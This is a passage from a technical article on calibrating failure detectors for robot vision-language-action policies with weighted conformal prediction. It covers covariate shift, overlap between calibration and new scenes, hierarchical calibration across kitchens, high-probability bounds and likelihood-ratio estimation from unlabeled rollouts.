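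An unfamiliar object can differ in ways the image shows, such as shape and color, and in ways it doesn't, such as mass. *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (2026) tested six VLAs on 23 tasks with simulated objects that kept their shape but gained the mass of realistic contents. Either the instruction or the image signaled the extra mass. Success fell, and most of the policies moved no differently when lifting the heavier objects. Three did change their movements. People lift heavy objects more slowly, but none of these three did. If X includes the signal, engineers can weight full and empty cartons differently. A kitchen with more full cartons breaks the premise if nothing visible or written distinguishes them from empty ones.

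### Whole rollouts and starting conditions

There is a physical argument for expecting covariate shift when the policy stays fixed. Let s₀ be the starting conditions of a rollout, including the positions of objects, their masses, the friction, the lighting, the camera placement and the instruction. At step t the state is s_t, the camera image is o_t and the action is a_t. The probability of a whole rollout in the source environments is

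P(rollout) = p(s₀) × ∏_t π(a_t | o₀, …, o_t) × T(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t),

where π is the policy and T the dynamics, meaning the way the world responds to an action. (The images follow from the states, so they add no factor that differs between places.) In the new scenes p(s₀) becomes q(s₀). If the policy and the dynamics are the same, all their factors cancel:

Q(rollout)/P(rollout) = q(s₀)/p(s₀).

The ratio depends only on how the rollout started, however long it runs. This is a special case of a formula that *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) uses to compare random processes in many sciences. In the general formula, the ratio for a whole sequence is the ratio for its start multiplied by a ratio for each step.

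The weights need the further ratios again if the engineers fine-tune the policy after calibration. Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2023), in *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes*, study the opposite case to the robot problem, in which the policy changes and the starting distribution stays fixed. They predict the total reward of a rollout, so their weights have to compare how likely each reward is under the two policies, which involves all the trajectories that could produce it. For a failure detector, keeping the policy frozen or recalibrating after an update is much simpler.

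The ratios also reappear if the dynamics change, for example because the gripper is worn or because people bump the table more often or switch off the light halfway through a trial. The rules of the trial, such as its time limit, matter too. The false-alarm bound that Römer and colleagues prove applies to successful rollouts no longer than a set maximum length. A longer time limit in the new scenes gives the failure score more time to reach a high maximum.

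The engineers also don't see all of s₀. They see o₀, the first image, and the ratio splits into two factors:

q(s₀)/p(s₀) = w(o₀) × q(s₀ | o₀)/p(s₀ | o₀).

Weighting by the first image supplies the first factor. The premise follows from this argument only if the second factor equals 1, meaning that the same first image comes with the same mix of hidden starting conditions in the old and new scenes. Friction is one of those conditions, so a slippery table can make the premise false even though the laws of motion are the same everywhere.

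### Choosing the covariate

The first image and the instruction are available in time to set the threshold, but a single image leaves a lot out.

Conditioning on the full history of observations would make the covariate-shift assumption much safer. The history shows much more about the scene, such as whether an object slides when the robot touches it. The detector also computes its score from these observations, so the complete history determines the score, apart from any randomness in computing it. The score's distribution given that history therefore can't differ between old and new scenes.

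The weight and the threshold that depends on it are then available only when the rollout ends, which is too late to stop the robot from dropping a cup. If the engineers knew that no weight exceeds some cap B, they could use B in place of w(x) and raise an alarm earlier. This keeps the guarantee, because a larger weight for the new rollout can only raise its p-value, which makes an alarm less likely. But the alarm can't sound unless the total calibration weight W is at least B(1 − α)/α, and for whole rollouts B could be enormous.

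Multiplying ratios over many steps also makes the weights very uneven. Chen and colleagues show that if the one-step ratios are independent and identically distributed, the average squared weight grows exponentially with the number of steps. If the average squared ratio at each step is 1.02, compared with 1 for identical processes, the average squared weight after 200 steps is 1.02²⁰⁰, or about 52. The effective sample size shrinks by roughly this factor, so 500 calibration rollouts provide about as much information as ten.

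Weights based on the history so far would be available in time, but they change at every step, and so does the threshold. Each new threshold gives a successful rollout another chance to trigger a false alarm, and the theorem covers only one comparison with one fixed X.

A policy embedding, the list of numbers into which the policy converts the first image, is a middle option between the full image and a simple description. *KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) uses embeddings from the predictive model as the covariate in its work on molecules. An embedding can leave out irrelevant details such as wall color, but it can also leave out relevant ones. If a glass cup and a plastic cup have the same embedding, the policy starts to move in the same way for both, but the cups behave differently in the gripper. The embeddings then don't show a change in the share of glass cups. Any method that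 reduces images to a few numbers has this risk.

The failure score at the first moment is an even smaller summary. The ratio is easy to estimate for a single number, but very different scenes can have the same initial score, and scores that start low in most rollouts probably don't distinguish old scenes from new ones well.

Using the final rollout score as X would be worse. The score arrives too late, and weights estimated from unlabeled rollouts could make the detector more tolerant because the robot is failing more. Suppose the robot fails more often in the new scenes and its failures have high scores. High scores then become more common, so high-scoring calibration successes get more weight and the threshold rises.

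### Weights for successful rollouts

Because the calibration rollouts are all successes, the correct weight compares how often x occurs among successful rollouts in the old and new scenes. Unlabeled rollouts from the new scenes include failures, and we don't know which ones failed.

Bayes' rule connects the two ratios. Among successes in the source environments, the frequency of x is

p(x | success) = p(x) × P(success | x) / P(success),

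and the same formula with q and Q holds in the new scenes. Dividing one by the other gives

q(x | success)/p(x | success) = w(x) × [Q(success | x)/P(success | x)] × [P(success)/Q(success)],

where w(x) = q(x)/p(x) is the ratio for all rollouts. Under covariate shift, success given x is equally likely in both places, so the middle factor is 1. The last factor is the same for every x, so it cancels from the weighted quantile.

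The engineers can thus use w(x), which they can estimate without outcome labels from the new scenes. If X is the first image, they don't need complete rollouts there either, only images of representative starting scenes taken with the robot's own camera.

The weighted threshold also requires successful rollouts with the same x to have the same distribution of scores in old and new scenes. Covariate shift includes this condition because it fixes the joint distribution of score and outcome given x. However, the condition can hold even when the probability of success given x changes. For example, if a faulty gripper drops one object in five at random, whatever the scene, every success rate falls by the same factor. That factor also cancels, so the weights remain correct if the surviving successes score as before.

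Two types of scene show what happens in other cases. In the source environments they are equally common, and the policy succeeds in 90% of rollouts in the easier type and 30% in the harder type. In the new scenes the harder type makes up 80%. Comparing all rollouts with all rollouts gives

w(harder) = 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and w(easier) = 0.2/0.5 = 0.4,

so each calibration rollout from a harder scene counts four times as much as one from an easier scene.

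The relative weight is also 4 when computed from successes alone. The harder type accounts for 0.15 of the 0.60 successes per source rollout, or 25%, and for 0.24 of 0.42 in the new scenes, or 57%. The exact ratios among successes are 0.571/0.25 = 2.29 for the harder type and 0.429/0.75 = 0.57 for the easier one. Both are larger than the ratios for all rollouts by the factor 0.60/0.42, which cancels in the relative weight.

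To get the weights right, the engineers have to keep the first images of their failed source rollouts, even though those rollouts play no part in setting the threshold. If they compared all the new rollouts with only the successes already in their calibration set, the weights would be 0.8/0.25 = 3.2 and 0.2/0.75 = 0.27, a relative weight of 12. That would be wrong because leaving out failures only on the source side makes scenes where the policy often fails look rarer in the source environments than they were.

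If the probability of success given x changes, unlabeled rollouts give the wrong weights even when the calculation is done properly. Suppose the success rate in the harder type also falls, from 30% to 10%. The harder type then accounts for 0.08 of the overall success rate of 0.26, or 31% of successes. The correct relative weight is (0.308/0.25)/(0.692/0.75), or about 1.33, but the estimate from unlabeled rollouts is still 4.

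The effect on false alarms depends on the scores. Suppose the calibration set is very large, the target is α = 10%, and successful runs always score higher in harder scenes than in easier ones. Suppose also that the scores within each difficulty level have the same distribution in the old and new scenes.

| Success rates in the new scenes (easier, harder) | Source rollouts compared with all new rollouts | Relative weight used | Correct relative weight | False-alarm rate |
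|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 30% (unchanged) | All | 4 | 4 | 10% |
| 90%, 30% (unchanged) | Successes only | 12 | 4 | 7.1% |
| 90%, 10% | All | 4 | 1.33 | 5.4% |
| 30%, 30% | All | 4 | 12 | 14% |

In the second and third rows, the harder scenes get too much weight, so the threshold is too high. The engineers would see fewer false alarms than they allowed for and miss more failures. In the last row, the policy has become worse in the easier scenes, so most of the remaining successes come from harder scenes. Those scenes get too little weight, and the false-alarm rate exceeds its target. An engineer who knows only that the robot now fails more often can't tell whether the threshold is too high or too low.

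Weights estimated from unlabeled rollouts can also make the threshold worse under label shift. Suppose overall success falls from 60% to 30%, but the harder type still makes up 25% of successes and 87.5% of failures. Its share of all rollouts then rises from 50% to about 69%. The unlabeled comparison therefore gives the harder type 2.2 times the weight of the easier type, although the two should be weighted equally and the old threshold needed no correction.

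### Evidence from gravitational-wave searches

Malz, Ashton and Colombo face the same problem in *Improving the Sensitivity of Gravitational Wave Detection with Weighted Conformal Prediction*. They sort candidate events into real signals and noise, using the outputs of four search programs as X. They calibrate separately for each label, and calibrating on signals alone corresponds to calibrating a robot on successes alone. Their new data have no labels, so they can't directly compare new signals with old ones.

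They tried four substitutes. Marginal weights compare all new candidates with all calibration candidates. Semi-conditional weights compare all new candidates with the calibration candidates of one label, which is the shortcut that gave 12 in the example above. The other two use pseudo-labels, which are guesses at the missing labels. One gets them from the signal classifier, and the other calls a candidate a signal if noise would produce an event that strong less than about once a year.

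The comparison used simulated test data, resampled to shift one search program's outputs toward lower or higher values without changing the probability of a signal given X. Only marginal weights gave accurate coverage under both shifts, though the classifier's pseudo-labels also worked under the upward shift. In further tests with weaker and stronger shifts, coverage with marginal weights stayed within the range expected from chance variation.

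Malz and colleagues call all four methods approximations and write that nobody can consistently estimate the ratio for one label without labels for the new data. That is true for shifts in general, but under covariate shift the marginal weights are exact up to a constant that cancels, as derived above. This explains why the marginal weights performed best in an experiment that preserved the probability of a signal given X. Malz and colleagues justified these weights by assuming that the shift affects signals and noise similarly, so that the marginal and label-specific ratios are about equal. The ratios don't have to be equal, since the threshold in the two-scene example was correct even though they were 1.6 and 2.29 for harder scenes.

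The derivation also explains the errors of the other methods. Semi-conditional weights are too large wherever the label in question is unlikely. Because pseudo-labels depend only on X, comparing new with old still gives the right relative weights among the candidates that the classifier calls signals. But the calibration set also contains true signals that the classifier calls noise, and the weight estimator has no similar examples to learn from. These signals are faint, which is probably why the method failed when the shift favored low values. On a robot, using the failure detector's own outputs as pseudo-labels would be circular, since successes that wrongly set off the alarm would count as failures.

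The team then applied marginal weights to a second simulated dataset from a later observing run, with 1,204 candidates. The weights improved coverage, but it was still too low by more than chance would explain. Malz and colleagues suspect that the change between the runs was not purely a covariate shift. Their score depends only on X and the label, so the score given both could not have changed. Either the probability of a signal given X changed, or the estimated weights had errors. For a robot, the distribution of scores given X and the label could also change, because successful rollouts from the same first image can have different scores.

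Laghuvarapu and colleagues apply the marginal recipe to molecules. They estimate weights from all calibration molecules and all unlabeled test molecules, then rescale the weights within each class before computing that class's threshold. For toxicity data, they calibrate on the nontoxic class. A robot engineer would estimate the weights from successes and failures together, then rescale them within the successes and calibrate on those.

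### When success given x changes

Wang and Qiao replace the covariate-shift premise with a weaker one. The probability of a label given x may change, as long as the ranking of inputs by that probability stays the same. In their example, the risk of a disease may differ between two populations, but a smoker's risk is higher than a nonsmoker's in both.

For a robot, this allows success rates to change as long as the harder scenes remain harder. The fall from 30% to 10% in the harder type meets the condition. Yet the correct relative weight went from 4 to 1.33, and unlabeled rollouts gave no sign of it. The preserved order justifies keeping a score learned in the source environments, but it doesn't supply the weights. Wang and Qiao use a separate ratio for each label, and their method assumes that some target data have labels. (Robust methods instead make the threshold more cautious, to allow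 for a worst-case change.)

In the two-scene example, the engineers could correct each weight by multiplying it by Q(success | x)/P(success | x). For the harder type, this factor is 0.1/0.3, which reduces the weight from 4 to 1.33. To estimate the factor, they would have to run the robot in the new scenes and label the outcomes. If the true success rate in harder scenes is 10%, an estimate from 50 labeled rollouts has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so the corrected weight could easily be off by 40%. Those 50 rollouts would also include only about five successes, too few to set a threshold directly.

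Part of the premise can be checked without labels. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* derives a two-sample diagnostic for the covariate-shift assumption. This kind of comparison suits a failure detector because the detector scores every rollout, whether it succeeds or fails. Under covariate shift, the scores of all source rollouts, weighted by w(x), should have the same distribution as the scores of all rollouts in the new scenes. A clear mismatch would mean that the premise is false or the weights are wrong, and a slippery table might well cause one. A match would be weaker evidence, because the success rate at a given x can change without changing the scores, especially if the detector distinguishes failures from successes poorly.

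## Whether the calibration rollouts cover the new scenes

Weighting only changes how much each existing calibration rollout counts, so it needs some rollouts that resemble the new scenes. The third premise, *overlap*, is that everything that can occur in the new scenes had a positive probability of occurring in the source environments (absolute continuity, written Q ≪ P). Where overlap fails, the likelihood ratio w(x) = q(x)/p(x) has a zero in its denominator.

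### Ten kitchens and an eleventh

Suppose engineers collect 20 successful rollouts in each of ten kitchens and then send the robot to an eleventh. If X is the first camera image, the tiles or window in it probably show which kitchen the robot is in. The eleventh kitchen had probability 0 during calibration and has probability 1 now, so its ratio is 1/0. Each of the other ten had probability 0.1 and now has probability 0, so its ratio is 0/0.1 = 0. All 200 calibration rollouts therefore get zero weight, and all the probability mass is placed at infinity. This makes the alarm threshold infinite, so the alarm never sounds.

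Now let X record only lighting and clutter. One of the ten kitchens is dim and cluttered, and so is the eleventh. The ratio for dim, cluttered kitchens is 1/0.1 = 10. The other nine kitchens get zero weight, so the total calibration weight is 20 × 10 = 200. The mass at infinity is 10/210, or 4.8%, which is just small enough for a finite threshold at α = 0.05. That threshold is the highest of the 20 scores from the dim, cluttered calibration kitchen.

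The coarser description creates overlap, but it makes the covariate-shift premise harder to believe. Successful rollouts in the eleventh kitchen must now have the same distribution of scores as those in the one dim, cluttered kitchen, even though the countertops and the camera placement may differ. Adding these details to X makes that premise more plausible and the overlap worse. The engineers need a description that is coarse enough for old and new scenes to share values of X, and detailed enough that whatever it leaves out doesn't affect the scores. Nothing guarantees that one exists. (Camera images contain so many numbers that scenes can also look completely separate because of irrelevant details.)

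Overlap can fail for only some of the new scenes. Let ε be the share of new-scene successes with an x that the source environments could never produce. Exact weights would give rollouts with such an x an infinite threshold, so the detector would miss every failure among them. If the engineers overlook this and give those rollouts finite weights, the bound still holds for the covered successes, but in the worst case every uncovered success sets off the alarm. The false-alarm rate can then reach (1 − ε)α + ε, which is 14.5% for α = 5% and ε = 10%.

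### Scenes as the sampling unit

The theorem also requires the calibration rollouts to be independent draws from the source environments. If the source environments are just the ten kitchens used for calibration, the 200 rollouts can meet this condition, but the eleventh kitchen is not a source environment. If they are the whole population of kitchens, the eleventh is included, but the rollouts are not independent draws, because the engineers sampled only ten kitchens and the 20 rollouts in each share a table, a window and a camera placement.

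Treating such rollouts as independent can raise the false-alarm rate even if the new kitchen comes from the same population as the old ones. Suppose one kitchen in ten is hard, and every success in a hard kitchen scores higher than every success in an ordinary one. The engineers record a very large number of successes in each of ten random kitchens, pool them and set the threshold to flag the top 5%. With probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, none of the ten kitchens is hard. The threshold then flags 5% of successes in ordinary kitchens and all successes in hard ones, for an overall false-alarm rate of 14.5%. If exactly one of the ten is hard, the rate is 5%, and with more hard kitchens it is lower. Averaged over all possible sets of ten kitchens, the rate is 7.6%, and recording more rollouts in the same kitchens wouldn't reduce it.

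*Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) develops hierarchical conformal prediction, which applies the ranking argument to groups instead of single observations. With K calibration kitchens, each kitchen gets mass 1/(K + 1), split equally among its rollouts, and the remaining 1/(K + 1) goes to infinity. Both the kitchens and the rollouts within each kitchen have to be exchangeable. For K = 10, the mass at infinity is 1/11, or 9.1%, so there is no finite threshold at α = 0.05, no matter how many rollouts the engineers record per kitchen. They need at least 19 kitchens, and with exactly 19 the threshold is the highest score recorded in any of them.

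This guarantee is for a kitchen drawn at random, but the owner of the eleventh kitchen may want a guarantee for that kitchen in particular. A detector that flags every success as a failure in one kitchen out of 20, and none in the other 19, has a false-alarm rate of 5% over the population. Duchi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios*, show that a distribution-free guarantee for each particular environment is impossible, although approximate versions can hold. They propose an intermediate guarantee, which covers most observations in most environments.

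For a robot, their method would first compute an ordinary conformal threshold in each kitchen and then take a conformal quantile of those thresholds. With ten kitchens and at least 19 successes in each, the result is the highest of the ten thresholds. With probability at least 10/11, at most 5% of the recorded successes in a new kitchen from the same population would set off the alarm. In kitchens where that limit fails, the method does not bound the false alarm rate. The chance of a false alarm on a single successful rollout in a random new kitchen is therefore at most 1/11 + (10/11) × 5%, or 13.6%. In tests on neurochemical sensing and species classification, Duchi and colleagues found that such methods can be conservative and that a little data from the new environment makes the prediction sets smaller.

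A few successful rollouts from the new kitchen can also reduce the number of kitchens required. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) uses about half of the early observations from a new group, here the kitchen, to adapt the score to that group and the rest for calibration. The early observations can't simply join the calibration set, because the new group, unlike the old ones, is incomplete. So the method picks an old group at random, assigns its size to the new group and removes that old group from the calibration set. The mass at infinity comes from the scores still missing from the new group.

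In the example with ten kitchens and 20 successes each, 13 successes from the eleventh kitchen would bring that mass down to exactly 5%. Calibrating in that kitchen alone would take 19 successes, only six more. Someone would also have to confirm that the 13 rollouts succeeded, and reweighting was supposed to make that check unnecessary.

If the kitchens where the robot will work differ systematically from the calibration kitchens, conformal prediction also needs weights. The simplest design that satisfies the theorem is one rollout per kitchen. The sample size in the formulas for weighted conformal prediction is then the number of kitchens, so a ratio of 3 at α = 0.05 requires 57 rollouts, each from a different kitchen.

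### Measuring partial overlap

Two numbers describe how far the new scenes depart from the source environments when overlap does hold. The first is the largest ratio B, the highest value that w(x) can take. The second is the *chi-squared divergence*, which measures how uneven the weights are:

χ² = (average of w(X)² over the source environments) − 1.

χ² is 0 when nothing has changed. Because w averages 1 over the source environments, the effective sample size of a large calibration set is about M/(1 + χ²). When the share of dim successes rises from 20% to 60%, the average of w² is 0.2 × 3² + 0.8 × 0.5² = 2, so χ² = 1 and the effective sample size is about M/2. B is 3 for this shift. In general, 1 + χ² is at most B and can be far smaller. The two are equal when every weight is either 0 or B, as for the eleventh kitchen described by lighting and clutter, where both are 10.

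Pournaderi illustrates the difference with a subgroup that makes up 0.05% of the source data and about 1% of the new data. The ratio is about 21 in the subgroup and 0.99 elsewhere, so B = 21. But χ² is only 0.2, and the effective sample size is 83% of M.

Suppose the subgroup is rollouts with transparent containers. Overlap holds because such containers occurred in the source environments, but a set of 50 calibration rollouts has only a 2.5% chance of including one of these rollouts. For a new rollout with a transparent container, the mass at infinity would be about 21/71, or 30%, so the threshold would be infinite and the alarm could not sound. At α = 0.05, a finite threshold would require about 400 calibration rollouts. Overlap concerns the probability of a kind of scene, so it can hold even if the calibration set has no example of it.

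### A guarantee for one calibration set

The conformal bound, weighted or not, holds only on average over calibration sets. The engineers use one set for every later rollout, so they may prefer a guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration set, the detector's false-alarm rate is at most α. In Pournaderi's simulations of a smooth shift with 2,000 calibration points, the plain weighted threshold's error rate exceeded the 5% target for about half of the calibration sets.

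Weighting makes this problem worse, as the airfoil experiment showed. In *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift*, Pournaderi and Xiang (2024) found a similar pattern on four public datasets, where the distribution of coverage across calibration sets had heavier tails with weighting. They also derived bounds on those tails, but the bounds contain an unknown constant, so an engineer can't use them to set a threshold.

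Detection may be less sensitive to the choice of calibration set. Huang and colleagues randomly split their successful surgical rollouts into calibration and test sets 500 times. The wrist-camera detection rate averaged 94.9% with a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points, which suggests that most failures scored well above any of the resulting thresholds. All these rollouts came from the original experimental setups, so the results don't show whether detection would be as stable in new scenes.

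### One inequality instead of many

Pournaderi's 2026 bounds have no unknown constant, and the proof is short. The proof uses a threshold that leaves out the mass at infinity. The full weighted threshold is never lower, so its false-alarm rate satisfies the same upper bounds.

Suppose the threshold turns out so low that its false-alarm rate exceeds α + γ. Let q be the score that a fraction α + γ of new-scene successes reach or exceed. (Assume there are no ties.) The number q is fixed and doesn't depend on the calibration set. The threshold must lie below q, and by definition the calibration rollouts at or below the threshold hold at least 1 − α of the total weight. So the rollouts below q also hold at least 1 − α of the weight, although on average they should hold only 1 − α − γ. Define for each calibration rollout

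U_i = w(X_i) × (1{S_i < q} − (1 − α)),

where 1{S_i < q} is 1 if the score is below q and 0 otherwise. A threshold that is too low forces the average of the U_i to be zero or more, but their expected value is −γ.

The U_i are independent and bounded, so a standard concentration inequality limits how likely their average is to stray that far. There is no need to control every possible threshold at once, because the argument only involves the fixed score q. Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of the U_i, gives

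P(false-alarm rate > α + γ) ≤ exp(−2Mγ²/B²).

Bernstein's inequality also uses their variance, which is small when α is small:

P(false-alarm rate > α + γ) ≤ exp(−Mγ² / (2Bα(1 − α) + (8/3)Bγ)).

To keep the rate below α itself, the engineers take the weighted quantile at level 1 − α + γ, with γ as a safety margin. This works only if γ is below α, since otherwise the level reaches 1 and the threshold is infinite. For B = 4 and α = δ = 0.05, getting γ below α takes about 9,600 calibration points with Hoeffding's inequality and about 1,100 with Bernstein's.

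Using B can greatly overstate the variance, which depends mainly on the ratios of the new-scene successes that score above q. These make up roughly a fraction α of the successes, and in the worst case they are the ones with the largest ratios. Pournaderi therefore replaces B in the main term with a *tail average*, the average of w over the fraction α of new-scene rollouts where w is largest. In the subgroup example with α = 5%, the 5% with the largest ratios consists of the whole subgroup (1.05%, ratio 21) and 3.95% of ordinary rollouts (ratio 0.99). The tail average is 5.2, so the calibration set's effective size in the main term is about M/5.2 points instead of M/21.

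A sharper proof could reduce these requirements only so far. For any covariate shift and any rule that sets a single threshold, Pournaderi constructs distributions of scores for which the false-alarm rate misses α, in one direction or the other, by at least

(1/(4√2)) × √((1 + χ²)α(1 − α)/M)

with probability at least 1/4, provided that M is at least B²/(4α(1 + χ²)). For the dim-scene shift with 200 rollouts and α = 10%, this is only half a percentage point. But it shows that the cost of a shift grows with 1 + χ²: doubling that number doubles the data needed for the same precision. It also means that a rule that protects most calibration sets must sometimes set its threshold higher than necessary, at the expense of missed failures.

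### Three other ways to set the threshold

The crudest alternative is to skip the weights and calibrate on the source data with the stricter target α/B. No kind of rollout is more than B times as common in the new scenes as in the source environments, so the false-alarm rate in the new scenes is at most B times the source rate. In the dim-scene example with α = 10% and B = 3, the engineers would allow 3.3% false alarms in the source environments. If the highest scores all come from dim scenes, the rate in the new scenes is exactly 10%. If lighting doesn't affect the scores, the rate stays at 3.3%, and the detector misses failures it could have caught.

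Rejection sampling, which Pournaderi credits to Park and colleagues, reduces the calibration set to a smaller one that resembles the new scenes. It keeps each rollout with probability w(X_i)/B. In the same example, it keeps every dim rollout and one bright rollout in six. From 160 bright and 40 dim rollouts, about 67 remain, and 60% of them are dim. The remaining rollouts are independent draws from the new distribution, so the engineers can use exact binomial calculations to set the threshold.

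The drawback is that only about M/B rollouts remain, and which ones remain is random. In the subgroup example, Pournaderi repeated the procedure 300 times on the same 5,000 calibration points, and the resulting error rate varied from 1.2% to 6.7%.

*High Probability Risk Control Under Covariate Shift* (Almeida, Bravo and colleagues, 2025) extends Learn-then-Test, which tests candidate thresholds one by one. Each calibration rollout contributes w(X_i) if its score is above the candidate threshold and 0 otherwise. The expected contribution equals the false-alarm rate in the new scenes. The procedure starts from the highest candidate and moves down as long as a statistical test shows that this rate is at most α. It uses every calibration rollout.

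Almeida and colleagues tested it on synthetic fraud detection, where the aim was to limit false positives and miss as little fraud as possible. Their method missed less fraud than rejection sampling did. Failure detection has the same aim, with failures in place of fraud.

Pournaderi's comparison gave a different order. The scores were the errors of a linear regression, and they varied most in the subgroup. The table shows the median threshold of each method in the subgroup example as a multiple of the plain weighted threshold, with α = δ = 0.05:

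| Method | 2,000 calibration points | 5,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source calibration at α/B | 1.99 | 1.88 | 1.82 |
| Importance-weighted Learn-then-Test | 1.57 | 1.27 | 1.11 |
| Rejection sampling | 1.37 | 1.18 | 1.08 |
| Weighted quantile with a safety margin | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.05 |

The safety margin in the last row uses the tail average and a somewhat sharper inequality than Bernstein's. Pournaderi did not run the version of Learn-then-Test that Almeida and colleagues prefer, so their method may perform better than the second row shows. The ranking of the methods also depends on the shift. Under a smooth shift with B = 4, where the tail average was almost as large as B, rejection sampling needed the lowest threshold with 2,000 points (1.10, against 1.13 for the other two methods that use weights).

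Clipping, which caps the largest weights, can help when large ratios are rare. In the subgroup example, a cap of 1 removes almost all of the adjustment for the subgroup's increase. The resulting error is at most about one percentage point, so the engineers can aim for 4% instead of 5% and treat B as 1.01. With 2,000 points, rejection sampling with this cap needed a threshold only 1.12 times the plain one, lower than any in the table. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (Wang and Goel, 2026) recommends clipping for ratios with no upper limit, where the variance of the threshold can cause serious undercoverage.

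All these methods need B, or a cap chosen in its place. The largest weight in a sample doesn't establish B, because the sample may not include a kind of scene with a much higher ratio. The tail average must also be estimated, and Pournaderi does this from unlabeled source data. In the subgroup example with 5,000 calibration points, 10,000 unlabeled points were too few, and the threshold rose from 1.10 to 1.29 times the plain one. With a million unlabeled points, it was 1.12 times the plain one.

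### Sample sizes in robot studies

Even without a shift, a guarantee for a single calibration set requires more rollouts than robot studies usually collect. If the threshold is the highest calibration score, it is too low for a 5% target only when all M scores fall below the 95th percentile, which has probability 0.95^M. Engineers need at least 59 successful rollouts to bring that probability below 5%.

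With a largest ratio of 4, at least 5%/4 = 1.25% of source successes must score above the 95th percentile of new-scene successes. The probability that none of M calibration rollouts does so is at most 0.9875^M, which falls below 5% at M = 239. The following table gives the number of successful rollouts at which each approach first produces a finite threshold at α = 5%:

| What the guarantee covers | Method | B = 1 (no shift) | B = 4 |
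|---|---|---|---|
| Average over calibration sets | Conformal, weighted if B = 4 | 19 | About 76 |
| 95% of calibration sets | Source calibration at α/B | 59 | 239 |
| 95% of calibration sets | Rejection sampling | 59 | About 240 |
| 95% of calibration sets | Weighted quantile, Bernstein | – | About 1,100 |
| 95% of calibration sets | Weighted quantile, Hoeffding | – | About 9,600 |

The 76 is for scenes with the largest weight, and about 240 rollouts leave 59 on average after rejection. Source calibration at α/B needs the fewest rollouts of the methods whose guarantee holds for 95% of calibration sets, but with 239 rollouts its threshold is the highest score in the set. Much of the difference between 239 and 1,100 comes from the looseness of Bernstein's inequality, so a detector calibrated on 500 rollouts would not necessarily do badly.

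Huang and colleagues' four tasks have 19 calibration successes each, and Agia's simulated tasks have 50 each. That is enough for the average guarantee without a shift, but no task has 59 successes. A policy that succeeds half the time would need about 480 attempts to produce 239 successes.

The number of scenes limits the guarantee more than the number of rollouts does. Both studies calibrated each task in a single experimental setup. If the scene affects the scores, each task has only one draw from the population of scenes, and hierarchical conformal prediction would put half of the mass at infinity. Collecting 50 successes in 50 different rooms would better support a guarantee about new scenes than collecting thousands in the same laboratory.

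## Estimating the likelihood ratio from unlabeled rollouts

Even when the calibration rollouts cover the new scenes, the engineers have to estimate the likelihood ratio w(x). They can do this with *unlabeled rollouts*, recordings from the new scenes that nobody has marked as successes or failures, because the estimate doesn't require outcomes. Each recording contains the camera images, the instruction and the robot's actions, as well as the failure score at every moment if the detector ran in the background. The outcome is missing because someone would have to watch the video or write a success test for that task to determine whether the cup reached the shelf.

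### The odds of a domain classifier

The usual method trains a *domain classifier*, which looks at a covariate x and outputs the probability that it came from the new scenes. Pool the covariates from both places and let ρ be the share from the new scenes. By Bayes' rule, the correct probability is

η(x) = ρ q(x) / (ρ q(x) + (1 − ρ) p(x)),

where p and q are the frequencies of x in the source environments and the new scenes. The odds η(x)/(1 − η(x)) therefore equal ρ q(x) / ((1 − ρ) p(x)), and solving for the likelihood ratio gives

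w(x) = (1 − ρ)/ρ × η(x)/(1 − η(x)).

The first factor corrects for the different sizes of the two samples. Suppose the engineers have 300 source rollouts, 20% of them in dim rooms, and 100 new rollouts, 60% of them in dim rooms. Each sample then has 60 dim rollouts, so the classifier should output 0.5 for a dim room. The odds are 1, and multiplying by the correction, 300/100 = 3, gives w = 3. For bright rooms there are 240 source rollouts and 40 new ones, so the odds are 1/6 and w = 0.5.

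The correction is the same for every x, so it cancels in the weighted quantile, and Tibshirani and colleagues omit it. Some of the checks described below need it.

Mittal and Gupta estimated weights this way for their Franka arm, where X was a single number, the rank of each movement's size. Under the strongest shift, coverage was 90.9% with estimated weights and 91.0% with exact ones. The conditions were ideal because Mittal and Gupta had built the shift to make the logarithm of the ratio linear in X, as logistic regression assumes.

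### From recordings to weights

The first step is to choose X. The ratio is easier to estimate when X contains fewer numbers, and Tibshirani and colleagues describe a case in which very few are enough. Suppose the new scenes differ from the old ones only in how often each lighting level occurs, and images taken at the same lighting level have the same distribution in both. The ratio for image and lighting together then equals the ratio for lighting alone, because the factor for the image given the lighting cancels. The ratio could then be estimated from light meter readings, without an image classifier. This assumption usually fails in a new kitchen, which differs from the old ones in more than its lighting.

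Next, the engineers assemble the two samples. The odds estimate the ratio between the two populations that supplied the data, so to get the ratio over all rollouts, the engineers need to keep failed rollouts in both samples. Under covariate shift, this ratio also gives the right relative weights for successes. The new sample contains failures because nobody has removed them. The source sample will lack them if the engineers reuse their calibration successes, the mistake that changed a relative weight from 4 to 12 in the earlier example. Failures can also go missing by accident, such as when laboratory staff delete aborted attempts and field staff keep them.

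The engineers then test the classifier on held-out data, which has to consist of whole rollouts rather than single frames. Suppose the new scenes don't differ from the source environments, so the correct weight is 1 everywhere, and there are 20 rollouts of 400 frames from each. If the engineers shuffle the 16,000 frames and hold out a fifth, almost every held-out frame has near-copies from the same rollout in the training data. A flexible classifier can memorize the 40 rollouts by their backgrounds and label the held-out frames almost perfectly. Its accuracy then looks like proof of a large shift, and its weights are either close to zero or enormous. If the engineers held out whole rollouts instead, accuracy would drop to about 50%.

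Rollouts from the same room also share a background, so if a room has several rollouts, the engineers should hold out whole rooms. With only one room on each side, no split helps, because any difference between the two rooms identifies the domain. Using one image per rollout, such as the first, removes near-copies within each rollout, but images from different rollouts in the same room can still be near-copies.

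The classifier should also train on data other than the calibration rollouts, as Mittal and Gupta assume in their guarantee for estimated weights. A classifier that has memorized the calibration rollouts as source data gives them weights near zero, but gives an ordinary weight to a later rollout outside its training data. Most of the probability mass then moves to infinity, and the alarm can't sound.

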